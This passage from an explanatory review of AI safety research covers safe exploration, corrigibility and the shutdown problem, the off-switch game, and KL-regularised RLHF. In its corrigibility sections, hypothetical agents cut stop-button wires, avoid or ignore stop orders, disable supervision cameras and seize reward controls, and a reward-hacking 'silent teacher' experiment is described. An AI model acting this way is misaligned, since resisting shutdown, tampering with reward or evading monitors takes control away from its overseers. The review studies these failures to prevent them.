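The proof splits the lost reward into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. If the total regret for avoiding catastrophe is at most $R$, the regret for reward is at most $(T+1)R$. So if $R$ falls to zero, the average reward lost per step does too.

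The agent never observes $\mu_t$ and learns only from the mentor's choices, so its behaviour doesn't depend on which harm $\mu_t$ represents. The bound on catastrophe therefore holds for every harm that satisfies local generalisation. The designers don't need to list harms such as power cuts or fires, or build sensors for them.

Both the regret and the number of requests grow at most like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. If we ignore constants and logarithms, that gives these figures for a run of a million steps:

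| Dimensions | Exponent | Share of steps on which the agent may ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% |

With ten dimensions, the share would reach 10% only after $10^{22}$ steps. These are upper limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial dataset could improve them considerably.

The agent also needs a perfect way to measure distance between states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to place them far apart. Likewise, two camera images of the passage might differ only in a thin line of pixels where the cable lies. An agent that treated the images as nearly the same would drive on without asking.

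### Learning to do better than a safe adviser

Kosoy compares the agent with the best possible policy instead of with its adviser. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and must have at least a small chance of taking a best action in every state. A porter who dawdles nine times out of ten would qualify, as long as the porter never does anything disastrous.

The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about both the world and the adviser, and it drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a set threshold. It picks one of the remaining hypotheses at random according to their current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the adviser never enters traps. Otherwise the agent lets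 the adviser choose.

If the discount factor is $\gamma$, the agent looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. The total reward it loses grows at most like the 3/4 power of this horizon, and its requests grow like the 1/4 power. For a horizon of a million steps, it loses about 32,000 points and makes about 32 requests, not counting constants that grow with the number of hypotheses.

These figures are much better than those for ten-dimensional states, but Kosoy assumes finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, with the truth among the hypotheses. As Plaut and colleagues point out, an agent with finitely many states could eventually ask about each one, whereas real situations never repeat exactly. Kosoy also assumes that the adviser is safe, so the theorem wouldn't apply if a porter who didn't know about the cable might steer the robot over it.

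### Abstaining when nobody can help

Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, acknowledges that companies may deploy more agents than people can supervise, and that a supervisor may answer too late. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replaced the mentor with an option to abstain, which gives a reward of 0. The agent can instead commit, which means running a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1, but the loss can be any size. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between situations.

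The agent always abstains outside a region of radius $\ln T$ around the familiar situation. It divides this region into small cells and commits in each one until the evidence shows that committing there loses reward. It is therefore cautious about distant situations but optimistic about nearby ones.

It can do this because no single mistake inside the region loses much reward. With $L=1$ and a run of a million steps, the radius is 13.8, so one mistake loses about 14 points at most. For a billion steps, the radius is only 20.7. The radius depends on the planned length of the run and doesn't grow during it. Liaw and Plaut proved that the average regret per step falls to zero if the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, even counting the reward the agent gives up by abstaining.

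They also proved that caution can't succeed if every situation is too unfamiliar. Suppose every situation is at distance $T$ and $L$ is 1. Committing either always gains 1 point or always loses $T-1$ points, and the agent can't tell which without trying. It might miss out on $T$ points by never committing, or lose $T-1$ by committing once. This is another version of the Heaven or Hell problem.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no mistake in this model is permanent, since a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. But an agent that commits on its first step regardless of the situation can still have infinite expected regret, because losses in very distant situations can be so large. An unbounded penalty can therefore rule out ordinary exploration even if it isn't permanent.

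### Making sure there is a way back

Engineers were working to prevent irreversible harm long before these papers. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) describe how a novice learns to fly a model helicopter by lifting it slightly and putting it straight back down. They call a policy safe at level $\delta$ if a robot following it could return home with probability at least $\delta$ when recalled at a random time.

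The robot also needs a single return plan that works despite its uncertainty. Suppose it has two possible maps, each with a different route back. If it can't tell which map is right, it could pick the wrong route and get stuck. Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on all large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently.

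They tested the method in a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The score is how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so some caution improved the score. But the best score came from the loosest of the three requirements, which allowed up to a 30% chance of being unable to return. An engineer who wanted only the best map would choose that setting, while someone who couldn't accept losing the rover would not.

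*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) describes a method that lets an agent visit a state only if the state is safe, reachable and has a safe way back. The agent starts in states known to be safe and measures a safety feature, such as the slope of the ground. It then uses a limit on how fast the feature can change to infer which nearby states are safe. For example, if a state scores 0.9, the minimum safe score is 0.5 and the score can change by at most 2 per metre, states within 20 cm count as safe.

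Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent explores everything it can safely reach, up to a small tolerance, without entering an unsafe state. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) also expands a safe set only where the agent can provably return.

### Where the two traditions differ

The safety researchers' tools resemble these older ones. Local generalisation is a similar limit on how quickly safety can change with distance, and Liaw and Plaut's familiar situation serves as a known safe starting point. The safety researchers also know the older work, since the 2024 paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell cites Moldovan and Abbeel as well as Turchetta and colleagues.

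The contrast is clearer with research that treats accidents as a cost to reduce. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) improves the safety critic, a network that predicts the cost of safety violations, and reports about 40% fewer violations. In the paper's example, a simulated car presses buttons while avoiding hazards. The new method's average cost per episode was 6.01, compared with 9.50 for an agent with no safety training, 5.96 for an ordinary safety critic and 5.57 for a more conservative one. Its advantage on this task was its reward, which was 6.38, compared with 5.12 and 5.48 for the other two critics.

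Suppose a similar improvement lowered the hospital robot's chance of causing a power cut from 1% to 0.6% per shift. The first power cut would then come after 167 shifts on average instead of 100. This would help if staff could restore the power in time, but if the first power cut killed a patient, the improvement would only delay the death.

Limiting total risk isn't unique to safety research, because Turchetta and colleagues also bound the chance of ever entering an unsafe state. The more important difference is whether someone has to identify the harm beforehand. Turchetta and colleagues' agent needs a measurement of the hazard, and Moldovan and Abbeel's rule protects only the robot's ability to return. A hospital robot could cut a ward's power and still satisfy that rule, as long as it could drive back to its dock.

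The agent that Plaut and colleagues describe relies on a mentor who avoids the harm and on a measure of distance that detects when the situation has become dangerous, so nobody has to identify the harm. If the measure ignores cables, the agent overlooks them, just as a robot would if its engineers had forgotten about them.

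## Whether deferring to a mentor makes an agent corrigible

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent and the agent that Plaut and colleagues describe both hand some decisions to a mentor, and each agent decides when to do so. Similarly, the hospital robot calls the porter when it calculates that it should. If the porter sees the robot heading for a patient on crutches and presses its stop button, that is a different kind of control, because the porter chooses when to intervene and the robot only has to allow it. Researchers use "deference" for both asking for help and accepting correction.

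### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list four requirements for a corrigible agent.

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
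4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, and builds new agents only if they are corrigible too.

None of these requires the agent to ask for advice. An agent that never asked could still be corrigible, provided it stopped when told to.

Most goals give an agent a reason to resist being turned off. Suppose the robot's deliveries are worth 0.6, a stopped robot gets nothing, and there is a 10% chance that the porter will press the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.54. If the time spent cutting the button's wire lowers the value of the deliveries to 0.59, the robot does better by cutting it. Rewarding the robot for being stopped doesn't easily fix this. A reward below 0.5 still gives it a reason to cut the wire, while a reward of 1 gives it a reason to drive at patients until somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of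 both results.

A payment of exactly 0.6 removes both incentives, but only while the deliveries stay worth 0.6. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a payment that adjusts so that the robot always expects as much from being stopped as from carrying on. The robot then has no reason to use resources to fit a stop button to a machine it builds. It may also have an incentive to press its own button. In their example, an agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an expected value of 5. Suppose the agent can build a small arm that presses its stop button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so carrying on is worth 10 and the payment for being stopped rises to match. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5. Soares and colleagues concluded that even this simplified shutdown problem had no solution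 yet.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets a narrower target. An agent should respond to shutdown requests, and not try to prevent them, in circumstances its designers specify. This target does not require the agent to be honest or to repair safety measures, and it allows the agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

Some recent work still treats asking for help as a form of corrigibility. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) describe a game in which an agent chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can shut the agent down or replace its action only if the agent asks at the same step that the person chooses to oversee. Overman and Bayati deliberately rule out other overrides to study what makes an agent ask, and they write that safety then relies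 on corrigibility.

They prove that acting alone can't leave the person worse off if it benefits the agent. The proof assumes that the designers have linked the agent's incentives to the person's in a particular way and that asking is a burden for the agent. However, a person in this game can't stop an agent that hasn't asked, which is the situation Soares and colleagues were worried about.

### What pessimism supplies

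One of Cohen and Hutter's corollaries bears on the robot's reason to cut the wire. They call an event possibly instrumentally useful if, in some possible future, the agent causes the event and still has a pessimistic value above zero. They prove that if an event has never happened and a program can check for it within the computing limit, it is very probably not useful in this sense. The chance of an exception has the same upper bound as in their main safety theorem.

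The proof reuses the altered copy of the true world in which the event ends all reward. If nobody has ever cut the robot's stop wire, cutting it has a pessimistic value of 0, while leaving it alone might have a value of 0.54, so the robot doesn't cut it.

Cohen and Hutter call this corollary fairly trivial, but it covers what the agent has a reason to do, whereas the main theorem covers only what the agent does. Soares and colleagues thought this difference was important. They objected to designs that penalise an agent for deceiving people or blocking its button, because the agent would still benefit from finding a trick that the designers' definitions don't cover. A pessimistic agent expects no benefit from a new trick, even one nobody has thought of, as long as a short enough program could recognise it.

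A pessimistic enough robot will also call the porter if it detects a broken button, just as it would after its first power cut.

This protection requires the same extreme pessimism as the main theorem. It also doesn't stop the robot from avoiding the button in familiar ways. A robot that has often parked behind the linen store, where nobody can reach the button, can park there again without doing anything unprecedented. Parking there just as the porter reaches for the button would be unprecedented, but this event takes more bits to describe, so covering it requires even more pessimism.

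### Tampering with reward

An agent that controls its own reward has a reason to keep people away from the controls. In Cohen and Hutter's keyboard example, the agent is unsure whether its reward depends on the operators' satisfaction or on which keys somebody presses. They point out that an ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to test which hypothesis is right.

For example, suppose the keyboard hypothesis has a probability of 20% and honest work is worth 0.6 under both hypotheses. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the keyboard hypothesis. Under the satisfaction hypothesis it is worth 0.55, because the agent loses some reward before going back to work. The average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.64, so the ordinary agent tries it. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses in its set values seizing the keyboard at 0.55, so it keeps working.

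Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter. One difficulty is that operators make typing mistakes. If the agent can see both the operators' mood and the keys they press, each mistake is evidence for the keyboard hypothesis. Suppose the satisfaction hypothesis gave each mistaken reward a probability of 1%, while the keyboard hypothesis predicted it with certainty. Two mistakes would lower the probability of the satisfaction hypothesis from 80% to about 0.04%. At $\beta = 0.99$, the agent would then ignore the satisfaction hypothesis and seize the keyboard, unless the set still included an altered copy in which seizing the keyboard ends all reward. Keeping that copy in the set generally requires a $\beta$ much closer to 1.

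### Stop orders and precedents

In Cohen and Hutter's model, the mentor chooses an action only when the agent asks, and the probability of asking falls to zero over time. The model has no special rule for stop orders, so if a porter shouts "stop", the robot receives this as an observation like any other and is not required to obey.

A sufficiently pessimistic robot would still hand over control to its mentor after the first such order, because any action it took next, even standing still, would be unprecedented.

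How the robot responds to later stop orders depends on what the porter did during earlier ones. If the porter always kept it still until somebody lifted the order, the robot has no precedent for moving under one, and it will stay put or ask again. But if the porter once moved it out of a doorway during an order, the robot has learned that its reward continues after such a move. The next time, it may ignore the order because finishing the delivery brings more reward than standing still.

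The same problem affects safety equipment. Suppose supervisors watch the robot through a camera, and the porter once steered the robot to switch the camera off for cleaning. The robot then received an ordinary reward, which ruled out the altered copy in which switching off the camera ends all reward. Cohen and Hutter's histories record actions, observations and rewards but not who chose each action, so the copy couldn't include an exception for actions the porter chose.

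If the supervisors interrupt the robot often enough to lower its value from 0.6 to 0.54, switching off the camera may become the better option under the remaining world-models. Switching it off with no cleaner present would still be unprecedented, but that event takes more bits to describe.

A mentor who never disables safety equipment avoids this problem, because a pessimistic enough agent will almost certainly never do anything its mentor would never do. But hospitals have to maintain their cameras, so somebody else would have to do that work by hand.

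### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the agent a positive reason to accept shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility but isn't sure what the person wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

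Let $U_a$ be the value of the action to the person, and let being switched off be worth 0. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting gives the robot $U_a$ when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. On average, this is at least as good as deciding alone:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U_a,0)]\;\ge\;\max\big(\mathbb{E}[U_a],\,0\big)$$

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

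*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

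Rob accepts Alice's veto because it is evidence that the booking would have been a mistake. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that this works only if the agent is already trying to optimise a person's utility, which is itself a difficult open problem. The argument fails for an agent that treats its goal as settled and human intervention as interference with no corrective value, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) puts it. Cohen and Hutter's agent maximises the reward it receives, so a stop order matters to it only if it affects reward. The hypothesis that reward depends on the operators' satisfaction would give the agent a reason to obey, but only while that hypothesis stays in the set of hypotheses it considers.

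### When the agent has learned enough

The main objection to the off-switch game is that the agent's reason to defer disappears as it learns. If Rob comes to believe that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the advantage of asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this advantage shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain.

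A small doubt about Alice can then outweigh the benefit of asking her. If her answer misrepresents her preference with probability $\epsilon$, asking is worth $40.5-41\epsilon$. Neth calculates that Rob does better by booking without asking once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. People would sometimes want an agent not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch. But whether Rob defers now depends on its prior beliefs about Alice, and Neth argues that these are presumably as hard to specify correctly as her preferences.

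Rob might also learn what Alice wants in some other way. Suppose her answers are wrong 2% of the time, so asking her is worth 39.7. Suppose also that her old emails would reveal her true preference. Rob would get 40.5 by preventing her veto, reading the emails and then deciding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source of information might disable its off-switch, learn from that source and then decide.

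Once an agent has learned all it can about what people want, it has no further reason to defer to them. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that expects to reach that point may already have a reason to avoid being shut down.

Some defenders of the approach reply that an agent that has correctly learned what people want would resist shutdown only when shutdown would be a mistake. They think the real problem is that nobody knows how to write a prior that would lead the agent to learn the right values.

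An example from Soares and colleagues shows why this doesn't satisfy the critics. Programmers tell an agent to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, expecting that they can simply express dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants make people more satisfied, and resists when the programmers try to stop it from drugging people. An off-switch is most valuable when the programmers have made this kind of mistake.

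*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) likewise gives examples in which programming errors in the reward function remove the agent's incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey suggests looking for systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module.

### Whether worst-case reasoning lasts longer

To see whether pessimism avoids this objection, suppose Rob has only two hypotheses: Alice would like the hotel, or she wouldn't. The first has a 90% chance of being true, and the second 10%. The booking is worth 45 if she would like the hotel and −5 if she wouldn't. Alice always answers correctly.

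| Rob's choice | Average value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 40 | −5 |
| Ask and obey | 40.5 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than booking by 5 in the worst case, compared with 0.5 on average. If Rob becomes 99% sure that Alice would like the hotel, the average difference shrinks to 0.05, but the worst-case difference stays at 5 as long as the bad hypothesis is in Rob's set. At $\beta = 0.95$, Rob would already have dropped that hypothesis. At $\beta = 0.999$, Rob would keep it until its probability fell below 0.1%, and would then suddenly lose its reason to ask. So when evidence can settle a doubt, pessimism only postpones the loss of Rob's reason to ask.

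Worst-case reasoning can also discourage asking. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, the worst-case value of asking is −0.1, so Rob would do nothing. Neth argues more generally that agents that give special weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could mislead them. Cohen and Hutter's agent is less vulnerable to this because it values the mentor's help using a randomly drawn world-model rather than the worst case.

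The result is different for an off-switch that nobody has ever disabled. An agent could read every email in the hospital and learn exactly what the staff want without changing how probable the altered copy is relative to the true world. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone however much it learns about people, and it loses that reason only when there is a precedent for disabling the switch.

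### Training an agent to ask

A misaligned agent might not want to cooperate with a mentor, and Plaut accepts that it would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. But Plaut intends asking for help to be part of alignment training, which can continue after deployment, rather than a monitoring system for catching misaligned agents already in use. The designers would make the agent uncertain about its true objective to give it an incentive to ask.

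This is a fair answer to the objection that a deceptive agent would defeat the method, since Plaut doesn't claim that the method would catch one. But the incentive is the same as in the off-switch game, so it could also disappear once the agent has learned enough. Plaut and colleagues' formal agent doesn't rely on this incentive, because its rule makes it ask for help whenever a situation is too unfamiliar. However, the rate at which it asks also falls to zero, and the rule doesn't cover orders it hasn't asked for.

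Training could instead target acceptance of correction directly. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown during training. According to the paper, this would plausibly make corrigibility a stable disposition.

### Deference as a goal in itself

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a goal instead of deriving it from uncertainty. The agent proposes an action and gets a score of +1 for waiting for the person's decision, or −1 for acting without it or switching itself off. This score always outweighs the agent's other goals, which are, in order of priority, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing its task. If Alice's answers were wrong 2% of the time, Nayebi's agent would still wait for her decision,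 even though booking at once would be worth slightly more. Learning more about Alice wouldn't change this.

Nayebi also proves that, for agents that maximise the expected sum of a single reward, no reward function meets all five of Soares and colleagues' shutdown conditions in every environment the proof covers. In these environments, the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its reward, and its reward function gives positive scores to some catastrophes.

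The proof doesn't directly apply to the pessimistic agent, which maximises a worst case instead of an average. If the agent has never tampered with its reward and is pessimistic enough, it assigns tampering a value of 0, however much reward tampering would actually bring. This defence no longer holds once there is a precedent for tampering.

Nayebi's design has its own weaknesses. The agent gets the maximum score for truthfulness if every sentence it writes is true, so it could mislead people with carefully chosen facts, the kind of trick Soares and colleagues expected an agent to look for. Nayebi acknowledges that learning accurate versions of the five goals remains a challenge, but proves that small errors in them create only a small probability of violating the safety conditions.

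Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, for instance if nobody stops it when they should. The proof that this agent benefits people on average assumes that the person switches it off whenever they expect that to be better than letting it act. The agent also waits for a person's decision whenever it can, so a hospital would need a porter with time to approve or reject everything the robot proposed.

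## Keeping a trained language model close to human behaviour

Developers first train a language model to imitate human writing by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. They then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores never capture exactly what the developers want, so engineers have long penalised the model for straying from the original predictor, called the base policy. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) concluded that this penalty would not restrain a much more capable model, and proposed a pessimistic replacement.

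### What the penalty does

The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a trained policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\pi_0$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_{a}\pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

Suppose a hospital's chat assistant has a base policy that ignores a nurse's question 1% of the time. If training raises this to 50%, the divergence from the base policy is 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.99), or about 1.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the trained assistant ignored every question, the divergence would be 4.6 nats. If the base policy never ignored a question, the divergence would be infinite if the trained assistant ever did.

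Training then maximises the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the divergence, where the developers choose $\lambda$. The best policy under this rule multiplies the base policy's probability for each reply $y$ by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\lambda=0.1$, a reply's odds relative to another reply rise about 150-fold if it scores 0.5 higher, and about 485 million-fold if it scores 2 higher. An increase that large can turn a reply that the base policy almost never gives into the usual one.

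The penalty was originally a defence against faulty scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The reward model is most reliable on replies like those it learned from. A policy that moves far from them can produce replies that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. An offline agent drifts in much the same way towards actions that its data barely cover.

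Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023. They built a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that nearly agreed with it on the base policy's outputs, then trained policies on the proxy. According to Cohen and colleagues, the real reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued, following a roughly quadratic curve.

### Whether developers still use it

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models had this kind of penalty. Published training reports no longer support such a general claim. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, drops the penalty because models that write out long chains of reasoning have to move far from their starting point. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, calls dropping it common practice and reports no over-optimisation or instability as a result. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops it because two graphics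 processors didn't have enough memory for both the model and a frozen reference copy.

Other developers keep the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an open model, a variant of which reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model's training objective still includes the penalty, with a corrected estimate that makes training more stable. *ReviewGuard* (2026) uses the penalty to guard against over-optimisation in a model that reviews scientific papers. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026) uses it in a materials science model to prevent degraded language, format drift and "exploitative outputs".

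*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also uses the KL divergence for a different purpose. It trains more than ten specialist models with reinforcement learning, then trains a single final model to match them by minimising its divergence from each. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) likewise follows reinforcement learning with this kind of distillation. Because the specialists have already learned from rewards, a final model's closeness to them is weaker evidence that it behaves like people.

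Many developers have also changed the reward. DAPO's rule gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, so a wrong answer scores −1 however persuasive it is. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for its earlier R1 model because of reward hacking, according to the R1 report as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). But a rule like DAPO's works only when a program can check the answer. For other tasks, DeepSeek has the V4 model itself grade responses against written criteria, so the judge is again a learned model.

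All these reports concern openly documented models, so they don't establish what developers of closed frontier systems do.

### Close to the imitation, far from the people

Suppose an unfamiliar alarm sounds on a ward. The nurses would never silence it by switching off the patient's monitor, but a model that imitates them gives this action a probability of 0.5%. The nurses' divergence from the model is only 0.005 nats, so the model is an excellent imitation by the usual standard. A trained policy identical to the model has a divergence of 0 from it, but an infinite divergence from the nurses, because the policy sometimes switches off the monitor, which they never do.

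Training can make matters worse if switching off the monitor earns a high reward, because raising the probability of doing so from 0.5% to 100% adds only 5.3 nats of divergence from the model that imitates humans.

More examples of nurses handling this alarm would lower the 0.5%. But there will always be situations with no examples, and in those an open-minded imitator has to give some probability to more than one way people might act. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows how much freedom this leaves. The theorem uses an ideal imitator, $\xi$, which averages over every computable model of behaviour. Each extra bit in a model's description halves its starting weight.

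Suppose an event $E$ happens for the first time after a history $h$. Pick any reward target $v$ below the best that the imitator's own predictions allow. The theorem shows that some policy beats the target from then on while staying close to the imitator. In bits, each worth about 0.69 nats, the proof limits its total divergence from that point to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;<\;d+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)$$

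$K$ is the length of the shortest program for something.

- $K(E)$ is the length of a program that recognises the event.
- $K(U)$ is the length of a program for the agent's goal. Adding up rewards takes a very short one.
- $K(v\,\xi(h))$ is the length of a program for the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history. The target can be adjusted to make this product simpler. Getting within 1% of the best reward takes roughly 50 bits, even for a history with a probability of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.
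- $d$ is a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy.

None of these terms depends on how safely the people in the training data behaved. The proof has four steps.

1. For each model of human behaviour on the imitator's list, construct a second model that behaves identically until $E$ happens and pursues reward from then on.
2. The second model needs only a limited number of extra bits, which is the sum on the right-hand side. If that sum is 100, its starting weight is at least $2^{-100}$ of the original's.
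3. The two models have made the same predictions so far, so the data have not changed this ratio.
4. When $E$ happens, at least $2^{-100}$ of the imitator's total weight therefore belongs to models that now pursue reward. A policy that acts as they do has a divergence of at most 100 bits, or 69 nats.

The pessimistic agent's safety proof uses a similar copy, in which the world stops giving reward after $E$. The agent plans for the worst case, so it avoids causing $E$. Here the copy is of a person who starts maximising reward after $E$, and averaging lets the trained policy treat this change as something a person might do.

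A budget of 69 nats has to cover the agent's whole lifetime, so at 0.001 nats per token it would last for 69,000 tokens. The agent could also imitate people perfectly until something new happened, then use the entire budget at once.

Better training data barely helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching step 1,048,576 is a simple event because the number can be written as $2^{20}$. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

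The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the budget, but not that training will find it. This result is alarming only if near-maximal reward requires something unacceptable, such as seizing control of the reward. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for a very capable agent in the real world.

They don't recommend replacing the KL divergence with total variation distance, another standard measure, which measures how much probability has moved. A 1% limit on that distance would let a policy give a catastrophe a 1% probability even if the base policy gave it none. A finite KL limit prevents this because the policy must give zero probability to anything the base policy gives zero probability.

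### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, as the base policy. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and an unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

A fixed penalty per token didn't work. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. So the researchers built a network that could not exceed a set divergence over the whole conversation, and tried limits of 10 and 20 nats.

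The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 50 tokens and scores 0.9, while a silent one takes 10 tokens. Over 250 tokens, ordinary conversation then earns a total reward of about 4.5, while silence earns about 12.5 because more exchanges fit.

The 20-nat agent used much of its budget early to establish the silence, and continuing it then added little divergence. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat agent used nearly all its budget trying to force silence, but it didn't succeed every time.

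GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimised teacher.

| Comparison | Which it more often judged better | Which it more often judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

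A policy within 10 nats of another can reliably do something that the other does only one time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitation but was more than 10 nats from human behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the conversation to 512 tokens without raising the limit on total divergence, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average divergence per token is small, and they advise developers to track the total.

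The experiment did not test the theory's claim that policies are simple *because* they nearly maximise reward. Silence is simple and probably optimal in this game, but it would be simple even if it weren't optimal. The results also come from one base model and one artificial task, and they exclude one of the seven training runs because its agent hadn't learned to earn much reward. The experiment is good evidence that training can amplify a simple, unlikely behaviour within a tight limit, but much weaker evidence about agents that wait for an unprecedented event and then seize control.

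### An imitator that leaves room for doubt

The proposed remedy is to replace the base policy with a pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator has many models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates, and acts as follows.

1. It ranks the models by posterior probability.
2. It keeps a model if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. The designers choose $\alpha$, and a smaller value keeps more models.
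3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the imitator has two models of what a nurse does when the unfamiliar alarm sounds.

| Action | Model A (90% probable) | Model B (10% probable) | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
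| Check the patient | 70% | 60% | 69% | 60% |
| Call a doctor | 30% | 35% | 30.5% | 30% |
| Switch off the monitor | 0% | 5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Ask the nurse | – | – | – | 10% |

When an imitator averages the predictions of several models, adding a strange model makes strange actions more likely, and reinforcement learning can then amplify them. Adding a strange model to a pessimistic imitator can only lower the probabilities it assigns to actions, so it asks for help more often.

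If the correct model of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, which is the guarantee that ordinary imitation couldn't provide. The correct model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting probability. If $w$ is 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 0.0001, that probability is at least 99%.

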